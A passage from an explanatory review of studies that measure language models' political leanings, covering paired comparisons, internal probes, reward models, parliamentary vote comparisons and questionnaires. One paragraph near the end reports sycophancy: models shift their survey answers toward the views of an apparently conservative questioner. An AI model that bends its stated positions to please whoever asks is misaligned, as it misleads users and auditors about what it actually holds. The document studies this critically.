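Researchers can also avoid asking for numbers by having a model compare two politicians at a time. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, compare the 102 people who served in the Senate between January 2019 and January 2021. For each of the 5,151 possible pairs, they asked three times which senator was more liberal, "based on past voting records and statements". When both senators were Republicans, they had to ask who was more conservative, because ChatGPT often objected that neither was liberal.

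To turn the answers into a scale, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for estimating the strength of players from the results of their matches. Each player i has a positive strength αᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = αᵢ / (αᵢ + αⱼ).

In a political version, party i "beats" party j when the language model names i as the more right-wing of the two. Suppose a researcher asks 20 times about each pair of three invented parties, the Greens, the Liberals and the Nationals:

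| Pair | Answer | Share | Probability from strengths 1, 3 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens and Liberals | Liberals, 15 of 20 | 75% | 3/(1 + 3) = 75% |
| Liberals and Nationals | Nationals, 15 of 20 | 75% | 9/(3 + 9) = 75% |
| Greens and Nationals | Nationals, 18 of 20 | 90% | 9/(1 + 9) = 90% |

Strengths of 1 for the Greens, 3 for the Liberals and 9 for the Nationals fit all three results exactly. Only the ratios matter, so 2, 6 and 18 would fit equally well. Taking natural logarithms turns equal ratios into equal distances and puts the parties at 0, 1.10 and 2.20. If the model had picked the Nationals over the Greens only 16 times, no set of strengths would fit exactly. The analyst would then choose the strengths that make the observed answers most likely. These put neighbouring parties about 0.86 apart and predict shares of 70% for each neighbouring pair and 85% for the Nationals over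 the Greens.

The distances between parties can be estimated only if the model is sometimes inconsistent. If it always named the Nationals over the Liberals and the Liberals over the Greens, larger gaps would always fit its answers better, and the estimates would grow without limit. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that analysts often use corrected or penalized estimates in such cases. These estimates are finite, but they can't show how far apart the model would put the parties.

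Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, applied the method to European parties at each European Parliament election from 1979 to 2019. They gave GPT-3.5 only the names and countries of two parties and asked which was more right-wing. They repeated this seven times and kept the most common answer, which discards how often its answers varied. When each pair counts as a single match and every party is compared with every other, a party's estimated strength depends only on its number of wins. Two parties then look far apart mainly because many others fall between them, so the order is more trustworthy than the distances, although Di Leo and colleagues call the distances interpretable.

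Both scales agree well with existing ones. ChatGPT's scores for senators had a correlation of 0.967 with NOMINATE. However, the prompt gave each senator's party, and putting all Democrats to the left of all Republicans would alone produce a high correlation. The correlation was 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

Where the scales disagree, ChatGPT's scores seem to reflect reputation. ChatGPT put Bernie Sanders furthest left, as political activists do, whereas NOMINATE places him closer to the center because he sometimes votes against his own party. ChatGPT ranked Mitch McConnell the second most conservative senator, but he is 38th by votes. Wu and colleagues also calculated the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and each of three other measures, holding the other two constant. It was 0.62 for activists' perceptions, 0.44 for votes and 0.30 for campaign donations.

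GPT-3.5's scores for European parties were likewise closest to expert judgments (a correlation of 0.78 in 2009) and furthest from scores based on manifestos. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the model measures a party's reputation more than its policies. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) asks about reputation directly. Its prompt asks which of two US federal agencies "is perceived to be more liberal", and the study then applies the Bradley-Terry model to the answers.

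This knowledge can be detailed. When Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT which senators were more likely to support gun control, its answers placed Sanders in the middle of the Democrats, which fits his caution on the issue. The same scores helped predict which Republicans would vote for a 2022 gun bill, although ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. These results don't show which senators ChatGPT would side with, because the researchers asked who was more liberal, and a model with any leaning, or none, could answer that correctly.

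### Ideology inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its answers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Each head outputs a list of numbers. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) tests whether a politician's ideology can be inferred from these numbers.

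They prompted three small models (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, with about 7 billion parameters each) to write a statement by each of 552 US lawmakers, and recorded the output of every head. They then fitted a linear probe to each head, which is a weighted sum of its numbers:

predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ.

The x values are the head's numbers. The researchers fitted the weights θ to predict the NOMINATE scores of half of the lawmakers, then tested them on the other half. For the best head in each model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.85. It fell to around 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, so the method doesn't find a pattern in just any set of labels.

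Kim and colleagues tested whether the models had simply memorized lawmakers' scores by applying the same probes, without refitting them, while the models imitated 400 news outlets. The predictions still correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80, so the probes had picked up something more general than individual lawmakers' scores.

But the prompts told the models whom to imitate, and the probes detected knowledge of that person's or outlet's politics. The probes also respond to views that a text describes without endorsing. In an essay on immigration, a probe gave a liberal reading for a passage describing supporters' arguments and a conservative reading for the opposing arguments. The readings can therefore swing between left and right even when an essay takes neither side.

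Kim and colleagues also showed that the direction influences what a model writes. They pushed the most predictive heads toward the liberal or conservative end while the models wrote short essays, and GPT-4o rated the slant. The correlation between the push and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. These correlations are again evidence about steering. All three models wrote somewhat liberal essays without any push, which does bear on their default position, although the prompt began the answer with "I believe that" and so ruled out declining to take a side.

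*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked outright, the model identified the author's party 64.4% of the time. A probe on one of its middle layers gave the Republican tweet the higher score in about 94.5% of Republican-Democrat pairs. Tam points out that these figures aren't directly comparable, since the first measures how often the model labeled single tweets correctly and the second how often the probe ordered pairs correctly. The probe also learned from labeled tweets, while the model had no such training for the task.

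Tam then removed the partisan direction while the model completed sentences. The model described Sanders neutrally, but it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and predicted that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the leaning may be spread throughout the model, that partisanship may involve several directions, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed. On any of these explanations, a researcher can't measure a model's leaning from this one direction alone.

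Giving the model a role in the prompt further complicates such measurements. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that liberal and conservative personas change how models represent ordinary English words, starting about halfway through the layers. A probe applied to a model playing a role would therefore partly measure the role.

### Reward models and TwinViews

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, which scores possible replies. The reward model learns from examples of replies that people preferred, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score highly. Researchers can therefore look for a political leaning in the scores, without asking a model for its opinion or assigning it a role.

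In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. They called this dataset TwinViews. Three publicly available reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap grew with model size, but the models also differed in training data and method, so size may not be the cause.

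Human raters' politics could explain this result, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. The statements came from science questions, Wikipedia, a quiz of common misconceptions, and a machine-written list, and the researchers removed the few examples with political content. They trained three sizes of the Pythia base model on each of the four datasets, and 11 of the 12 combinations favored the left-leaning statements.

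The average hides large differences between topics. Each number in the table is the researchers' overall estimate plus their adjustment for that topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

| Topic | Publicly available reward models | Models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
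| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

This result doesn't show that left-leaning opinions are truer. A fact about leaf structure has no obvious connection to labor unions, and the researchers couldn't explain why training on such facts should produce a political leaning. They considered writing style as a possible cause, since false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more words like "not". A simple model that used only short word sequences reproduced the pattern for the machine-written facts, but not for the other three datasets.

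The leaning might also come from Pythia itself, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests. All 12 combinations started from the same family of base models, so 11 out of 12 is weaker evidence than 11 independent results. Fulay and colleagues don't report training on the same facts with the true and false labels shuffled, which would show how much of the leaning depends on truth.

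Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two sides of each statement pair similar in style and length, but the prompt they print doesn't include that instruction. Some pairs also aren't real opposites. In one, the left-leaning statement supports equal rights for LGBTQ+ people in general terms, while the right-leaning one supports restricting marriage and adds that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. In another, the right-leaning statement says people should rely on private cars, which many conservatives would not say. A reward model might score the left side of these pairs higher because it is more broadly appealing or less harsh.

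Other pairs mix values with predictions. The left-leaning statement on clean energy predicts jobs, and the right-leaning one predicts wasted money and distorted markets. A model trained on truthfulness could rank one higher because it rates that statement's prediction as more plausible, which is closer to knowledge than to preference.

Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statement on the wrong side. But when they had a small Google model classify all the statements, the average probability of being liberal was 81% for the left-leaning ones, while the average probability of being conservative was only 65% for the right-leaning ones. GPT-3.5 apparently made the right-leaning statements less distinct. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written statements can carry the biases of the model that wrote them.

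Even with perfect pairs, a reward model's score would show which way one part of a chatbot's training pushes it, not what position the finished chatbot would express. The chatbot could still refuse to take sides.

### Designs that could isolate a preference

Besides leaving out the role, a test of preference should leave out the names of politicians, parties and ideologies. The researcher would ask an unmodified model two questions about the same pair of statements in separate conversations: which one is further left, and which one the model agrees with more. Here is how four imaginary models might answer, as the share of pairs in which they pick the left-leaning statement:

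| Model | Further left? | Agrees more? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | Knows the spectrum and leans left |
| B | 95% | 50% | Knows the spectrum, with no overall leaning |
| C | 50% | 80% | Leans left without recognizing the sides |
| D | 50% | 50% | No evidence of either |

A persona prompt could make A and B look identical, because both can answer as any side would. C would do badly in an assigned role despite having a clear leaning. B's 50% might be an average of strong preferences in opposite directions on different issues, so the researcher should also report the results by topic.

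The statements should come from people who hold the views, and readers from both sides should confirm that each pair is fair and equally clear. The researcher should separate policies ("raise taxes on wealth") from predictions about their effects. The model should also be able to accept both statements or reject both. Each pair should be presented in both orders, because reversing the order changed the answer in nearly 9% of pairs in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026).

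A researcher could start with the Cyprus quintuplets, using only the Progressive-Left and Conservative-Right statements to avoid the uncertain boundaries between neighboring positions. Putting both questions to the original Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 would then provide the baseline that the fine-tuned copies lack.

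## Comparing models with legislators on recorded votes

Recorded votes let researchers compare unmodified models with people who faced the same choices. The researcher asks a model to vote on a bill or motion that a parliament has already decided, and repeats this many times. The usual scaling methods can then place the model among the legislators. Paschalides and colleagues did something similar with simulated co-sponsorship, but every version they tested had been given a named ideology or political training.

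Aldahoul and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their first version, from 2025, covered 31 models, and the 2026 revision, which has a new title, covers 43. They compared the models with three groups of Americans, changing the assigned role each time:

| Comparison group | Items | Role in the prompt | Where the models land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress since 2007 | 1,221 bills | Member of the House | Mostly between the parties |
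| 16 Supreme Court justices | 1,749 cases since 2006 | Supreme Court judge | Left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy |
| 60,000 voters | 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey | Voter | All on the Democratic side |

Each comparison included 40 to 42 models. None of the roles specified a party or ideology, so the answers are evidence about the models' default positions.

### Moderate beside legislators, liberal beside voters

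On the main left-right dimension of congressional voting, the models spread across almost the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans, where there are few real politicians. In the House of 2023–2024, even the most conservative Democrat was to the left of the most moderate Republican, according to *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025).

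A model can be placed in the middle without being moderate. In the earlier example, the left favored two of the four bills and the right favored the other two. A model that votes yea on all four agrees with Adams, at the left end, on two bills and with Dunn, at the right end, on the other two, so the scaling method places it halfway between them. A model that votes at random will also tend toward the middle. Each model's share of yeas and its record on bills that split the parties would help distinguish these cases from real moderation.

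Aldahoul and colleagues also estimate a second dimension, which they interpret as civil rights and social justice, and conclude that the models are very liberal on it. But they also write that the positive end of this axis represents conservative attitudes and that most models sit "well above the Republican distribution", which would make the models conservative. The dimension may not be about civil rights at all. The models' votes were part of the table, so it could partly reflect whatever distinguishes models from politicians, such as a tendency to approve bills.

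The court comparison has similar problems. Every model on the published scale is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy, and the most liberal are also to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson. Yet most models agree with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because many decisions are unanimous. The researchers found the justices' votes for only 1,444 of the 1,749 cases, so the other 305 can't show which justices a model resembles. The small model Llama 3.2 1B was the most conservative in the first version, slightly to the right of Brett Kavanaugh, but it is among the most liberal in the revision, which has more cases and a "neither" option.

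The survey gives a much clearer result. Aldahoul and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the single dimension that explains the most variation in the answers (32%). The average strong Democrat scores about −3 on it and the average strong Republican about +4.2. Every model has a negative score. Even the most conservative models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku, are only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat, and GPT-4o is to the left of the average strong Democrat.

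Part of this contrast comes from the comparison group. Aldahoul and colleagues code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculate the variance. If a share p of the answers is on one side, the variance is

4p(1 − p).

The average model's variance of 0.60 corresponds to choosing one side, normally the liberal one, about 82% of the time. The median voter's variance of 0.79 corresponds to 73%. The median member of Congress has a variance of 0.19, which corresponds to siding with their own party 95% of the time. The average model is therefore more one-sided than most voters but less one-sided than most legislators.

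But the change in comparison group can't fully explain the difference, because it wouldn't have changed the models' order relative to one another. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal on bills and the most conservative on the survey. The questions and the assigned role also changed, so the study can't show how much each change contributed. Measures of human politicians' positions disagree too. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) examines whether moderate members of Congress vote against their party more often. Among Democrats, the relationship is less than a third as strong when moderation is measured from party platforms instead of votes, and it disappears when moderation is measured from campaign finance data.

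### What an average position hides

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored the models separately on eight issues. On each scale, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The last row gives the simple average of the eight scores.

| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 0.06 |
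| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.46 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet's average is close to the median voter's, but its apparent leaning depends on the issue. It is to the right of the average strong Republican on guns and to the left of the average strong Democrat on health care and spending. GPT-4o is at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on every issue.

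About half of the models' issue positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3% are to the right of the average strong Republican. The first figure is less extreme than it sounds because it compares individual models with a group average. Health care, for example, has only four questions. If 85% of strong Democrats give the liberal answer to each, about half of them will give it all four times, even if their answers are unrelated, and so be more liberal than their own group's average. Of the 39 models in the researchers' table, 32 have the same health care score, −0.21, probably because they gave the same four answers.

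The first version's title called models "usually ideologically inconsistent", but the revision finds them about as consistent on the survey as strong partisans, whose average variance is 0.61. The models are less predictable on bills and court cases. When each vote counts as +1 for matching the Republican majority or −1 for matching the Democratic one, their median variance is 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on cases. These variances correspond to splits of 79% to 21% on bills and about 55% to 45% on cases, so only the cases are close to an even split, although Aldahoul and colleagues describe both that way. They attribute the scatter to the text of bills and cases, which rarely makes the political direction obvious.

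The researchers contrast these figures with the much lower variances of legislators and justices, but they score models differently from these officials. Members are scored on party loyalty, so a Democrat who always votes with the party has a variance of 0. On a bipartisan bill, a yea matches the majorities of both parties. If the researchers count such votes as Republican matches, the same Democrat would look inconsistent when scored like a model. Limiting the comparison to votes that split the parties, and scoring everyone the same way, would avoid the problem.

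### Before and after instruction tuning

To find out where the leaning comes from, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families. They ran each version ten times, listing "support" first in half the runs and "oppose" first in the other half, and kept its most common answer to each question.

| Model family | Leftward shift, 2022 survey | Leftward shift, 2024 survey | Conservative answers before tuning (2022) | Conservative answers after tuning (2022) |
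|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 46% | 20% |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 26% | 17% |

These shifts are large, since about seven points separate the average strong Democrat from the average strong Republican. The base models mostly scored near the political center, although Llama was already between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 survey. After tuning, all three were close to strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the leaning or greatly amplifies it, and that their scores apply to the tuned models people use, not to the base models.

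The results are good evidence that the assistants lean further left than their base models, but weaker evidence that the base models are politically balanced. Qwen's base model gave 46% conservative answers, which is hard to distinguish from answering at random. Tuning may have taught it to answer the questions, and so revealed a leaning it had already learned from its training text.

The researchers checked that the three base models mostly gave the same answers with the options in either order, and they excluded a fourth, Mistral Nemo, that always chose the first option. But a model that supported every proposal, whatever the order, would pass this check and still score near the middle on a mix of liberal and conservative proposals. Three families are also too few to show that tuning always has this effect, and the comparison doesn't separate the stages of tuning. Fulay and colleagues found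 that reward models give higher scores to left-leaning statements, which suggests one possible source of the effect.

### Changing the prompt, and ordinary conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the wording of the survey prompt caused the leaning. Three variants of the prompt kept the voter role but replaced "pretend" with another verb, one removed the role, and one asked the model to answer "as an LLM". They measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when all answers match and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Average kappa was 0.77 for the new verbs, 0.72 without the role, and 0.62 for "as an LLM".

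The researchers' description of the positions as "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb is too strong for individual answers. For a model that supports half of the proposals, a kappa of 0.72 means that 14% of its answers changed, or about 13 of the 92 questions. Its overall leaning could stay the same if the changes went in both directions. Kappa doesn't show whether it did, but recalculating each model's position under every prompt would. The averages also leave out ten models, including GLM 5 Turbo and Phi 3.5 MoE, that took a stance on fewer than half of the questions under at least one wording.

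These checks cover only the survey. For bills, the first version tested whether the order of the answer options changed the votes of the 31 older models. Median agreement between orders was 0.81 on bills and 0.88 on the 2022 survey. Llama 3.2 1B's agreement on bills was −0.10, slightly worse than chance, so any political position estimated from its votes means very little.

To look beyond forced choices, Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models political questions from real ChatGPT conversations. Three other models judged the new replies and the original ones from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The net liberal lean is the percentage of replies judged liberal minus the percentage judged conservative.

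| Model | Neutral | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 80.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.2% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.4% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.4% | 23.5 |

All the models lean left, but most of their replies are neutral, which isn't an option in a survey that accepts only "support" or "oppose". Grok's net lean is small, but it gave a larger share of both liberal and conservative replies than the original models did. The judges agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.38). The researchers state that no laboratory supplied both a judge and a model that wrote replies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral each did.

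In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, models instructed to argue one side shifted people's policy positions toward that side by 10.6 percentage points more than models without such instructions. The models without these instructions had no detectable effect, which contradicts the first version's conclusion that chatbots persuade people even when only providing information.

### From Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions to a political map

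American results might reflect the two-party system. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoliBias, a set of three datasets from countries with many parties: 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024, 10,584 Norwegian motions from 2018 to 2024, and 2,480 Spanish motions from 2016 to 2025. Models are prompted, without an assigned role, to vote for or against each motion, with abstention as a third option for the Spanish ones.

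The researchers then place the models on the map of the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, whose experts rate parties on an economic left-right scale and on a cultural scale called GAL-TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Partial least squares is a statistical method that learns how votes predict these ratings. Here is a small example with one scale:

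| Party | Expert rating (0 left, 10 right) | Wealth tax | Business tax cut | Flood relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Center | 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Right | 8 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The method first subtracts each column's average. It then gives every motion a weight by multiplying each party's vote by its rating and adding up the results:

w = Xᵀy,

where X is the table of votes and y the list of ratings. The weights come to −6 for the wealth tax, +6 for the business tax cut and 0 for flood relief, which doesn't distinguish the parties. Only the proportions matter, so a party's score is its vote on the tax cut minus its vote on the wealth tax, or −2, 0 and 2. A regression then gives the formula

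rating = 5 + 1.5 × score,

which reproduces all three expert ratings. The analyst can now apply the same weights and formula to a model's votes. With thousands of motions and two scales, the method may combine several such scores.

In the real data, the researchers repeatedly left out one party and used the others to predict its ratings from votes. The predictions explained between 81% and 97% of the variation in the ratings. A different method, ridge regression, placed the models in very similar positions. These checks show that the mapping works for parties, but a language model may not vote like any party. In the small example, a model that votes for everything and a model that votes against everything both have a score of 0 and a rating of 5, the same as the Center party.

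Chen, Burakowski and colleagues summarize the models as center-left and liberal-progressive in all three countries, but the models' positions on the map vary by country. In the Netherlands, they score about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the cultural one, near the Christian Democrats and far from the progressive parties, which score 1 to 2 on the cultural scale. In Norway, they are closer to Labor and the parties to its left. In Spain, they are nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties, and their positions form an almost straight diagonal line. This could mean that the models differ mainly in one respect, such as how often they vote yes, or it could result from using a single score to predict both scales.

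The models lean left more clearly when their votes are compared directly with those of each party. In every country, they voted most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with the radical right. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) also reports that 66 models' agreement with Swiss parties declines from left to right, although the models' average position on its map of parliament is nearest to two centrist parties.

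The models in PoliBias were already old when the study appeared in January 2026. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, so it is wrong to call them "current-generation". Newer models in Aldahoul and colleagues' survey also lean left, but a recent model might not have the same coordinates on the Dutch map.

### Paraphrases and party names

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues repeated the Dutch and Norwegian tests with several versions of the prompt. They added detail, replaced "for" and "against" with pairs such as "support" and "oppose", and reversed the order of the options. The smaller models changed some of their votes, while the two GPT models rarely did, but the models' positions on the map and their agreement with parties stayed nearly the same. Aldahoul and colleagues' survey lacks such a check for sensitivity to the prompt.

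The researchers also recorded the probability each model gave to each possible answer, which shows how close each vote was. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini usually gave one answer almost all of the probability. The researchers interpret this as strong ideological commitment, but it shows only that the votes were not close, since a model can give just as much probability to approving every motion.

Another test adds a party's name to the prompt and leaves the motion unchanged. For each party, the Entity Bias Index is

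(share of motions supported with the party's name − share supported without it) × 100%.

If a model supports 70% of motions when the prompt names no party and 60% when it attributes them to Vox, Spain's radical-right party, the index is −10%. Most models supported motions less when the prompt attributed them to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini's support dropped strongly in all three countries. Increases in support for motions attributed to left-wing parties were smaller and less consistent.

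This is PoliBias's most persuasive result, because the comparison doesn't depend on the map or on a model's general tendency to approve. It also strengthens the worry about Paschalides and colleagues' co-sponsorship test, where the prompt gave the sponsor's party. But some reactions had little to do with ideology. Mistral 7B's support fell under nearly every Norwegian party's name, and DeepSeek 7B's fell under almost every Spanish one. Adding an invented party would show how much of the change comes from mentioning any party at all.

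### Predicting how a politician will vote

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) introduces EuroParlVote, which links about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament to the speakers' recorded votes. A model receives the topic and the speech and has to vote as the speaker would. The benchmark therefore tests how well models predict politicians' votes, and "bias" here means that they predict the votes of some political groups more accurately than those of others.

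GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models, at 84.2% on a test set with equal numbers of votes for and against. These are its results for each group, from left to right:

| Political group | Speech and topic only | With the group's name |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 75.2% | 77.4% |
| Greens | 66.2% | 67.6% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 88.1% | 87.7% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 88.5% | 89.9% |
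| European People's Party | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 86.1% | 88.6% |

Yang and colleagues describe a "left–centrist bias", but GPT-4o predicted the far right's votes much better than those of the Greens or the Left. Even a steady change in accuracy from left to right would not show a model's political leaning, because votes are easier to predict from some speeches than from others. GPT-4o sometimes mistook criticism for opposition. In one case it wrongly predicted a vote against by a speaker who called a policy's implementation disappointing but still wanted to proceed. This kind of error alone would make it hard to predict the votes of a group that often criticizes proposals and then supports them.

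### Why legislators and models may vote differently

Legislators often vote for reasons that don't apply to a model. In the EuroParlVote data, members agreed with their group's majority 95.3% of the time on average, so a vote often reflects the group's decision more than the individual's opinion. A model that responds only to the merits of each bill may therefore look moderate beside members who follow the party line. Protest votes, like Adams's against the minimum wage bill, also distort estimates of where members stand, and *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) proposes a way to detect them.

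Being in government also affects how a party votes. Motions often ask the government to act, and governing parties may reject them even when they like the goal. A model has no government to defend, so it could agree with opposition parties because both approve more motions. A model that supports 90% of motions will agree 78% of the time with a party that supports 85%, but 46% of the time with one that supports 45%, even if their votes are unrelated. Comparing each model with a program that casts the same number of yes votes at random would show how much agreement remains after accounting for how often the model votes yes.

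Government and opposition roles can't fully explain the PoliBias pattern. In Spain, the Socialists have led the government since 2018, and the models still agreed least with the conservative and radical-right opposition. A tendency by the models to approve proposals could still contribute to the Spanish result if left-wing parties voted yes more often than right-wing ones.

Models may also have memorized real votes. If a bill's result was in the training data, a model might repeat it instead of choosing a position, and because many floor votes succeed, this could bias the model toward yea. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B only the topic and the speaker's gender, without the speeches, accuracy fell to about 50% and both models predicted "for" almost every time. This doesn't rule out memorization, because the prompt omitted the speaker's name and political group. A better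 test would compare a model's votes on bills from before and after its training cutoff, using bills with similar subjects and levels of partisan conflict.

The result without speeches also shows how much context matters. Legislators know who proposed a bill, what the alternatives are and what their party wants. Aldahoul and colleagues left out committee and procedural votes because they couldn't give the models enough background. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, so that persuasive language in the rest wouldn't influence the answer. This also removed the reasons for the motion, and a model's vote is weak evidence of its political leaning if the model doesn't understand what the vote is about.

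## Questionnaires, and whether they predict choices on concrete proposals

Answering a questionnaire takes less background knowledge than judging a bill, because each item is a sentence or two that a model can answer without knowing who proposed it. To turn the answers into a political position, the researcher labels each proposition as left-wing or right-wing. In a simple version, agreeing with a right-wing proposition or disagreeing with a left-wing one scores +1, the opposite answers score −1, and the average is the model's position.

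Response habits can distort such a score. If seven propositions out of ten are right-wing, a model that agrees with everything scores (7 − 3)/10 = +0.4, and a model that disagrees with everything scores −0.4, although neither has responded to the content. With five of each kind, both models would score 0 and look moderate, just as a model that approves every bill does.

### Tests made for people

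Comparing models with people on the same test requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Position* (2025) explains that the items must measure the same thing in both groups, or equal scores will mean different things. Researchers can check this by estimating how strongly each item reflects the underlying trait, separately for people and models.

Personality tests tend to fail the check. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three models took a standard personality questionnaire. They agreed both with items and with their opposites, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers didn't group into five traits as people's answers do. The usual statistic for internal consistency still looked good. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 45 human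 questionnaires, and a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. Tests that separate many traits in people may therefore measure largely one thing in models. Political questionnaires could do better, but their users have to show that they do.

People also adjust their answers to the interviewer, and models seem to do something similar. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 partisan survey questions. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions, but on only 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view". However, a model could take that wording as an instruction to answer as a conservative, which would make it a persona prompt.

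### Why survey items show a smaller leaning

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, wanted a measure based on political science. They treat an ideology as a set of connected and stable views, so a model that argues for both sides has no leaning. They also separate economic from cultural issues. Their items come from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades and whose development is well documented. By contrast, the Political Compass, which includes a proposition about astrology, has published little about how it wrote or tested its propositions.

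The researchers combined the compass's 62 propositions with 27 survey items. GPT-4 wrote a reworded version and a politically reversed version of each. The researchers presented every version with ten different introductions, including "Please give your opinion" and a blank one. Eleven models answered every combination three times, giving 88,110 answers. Most were free text, and a classifier labeled them as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The researchers discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier's confidence was low.

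For the statements on each side, they calculate

bias = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral),

and the overall leaning is

(bias toward right-wing statements − bias toward left-wing statements) / 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, for a bias of 0.5. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, that bias is −0.3, and its leaning is (−0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.4.

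No model was clearly right-wing. The base models of the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families scored near zero, with wide margins of error, and their instruction-tuned versions were further left. GPT-4 was close to the center, and GPT-3.5 leaned considerably to the left. Even the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the corner of the map. All of these models are now several generations old.

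The compass exaggerated the leaning of some models, most visibly GPT-3.5. The two tests gave significantly different results for four of the eleven models, while GPT-4 scored much the same on both. The two tests' rankings of the models had a Kendall correlation of 0.60 on culture and 0.71 on economics. This means both tests placed the same model further left in 44 of the 55 pairs of models on culture and in 47 on economics.

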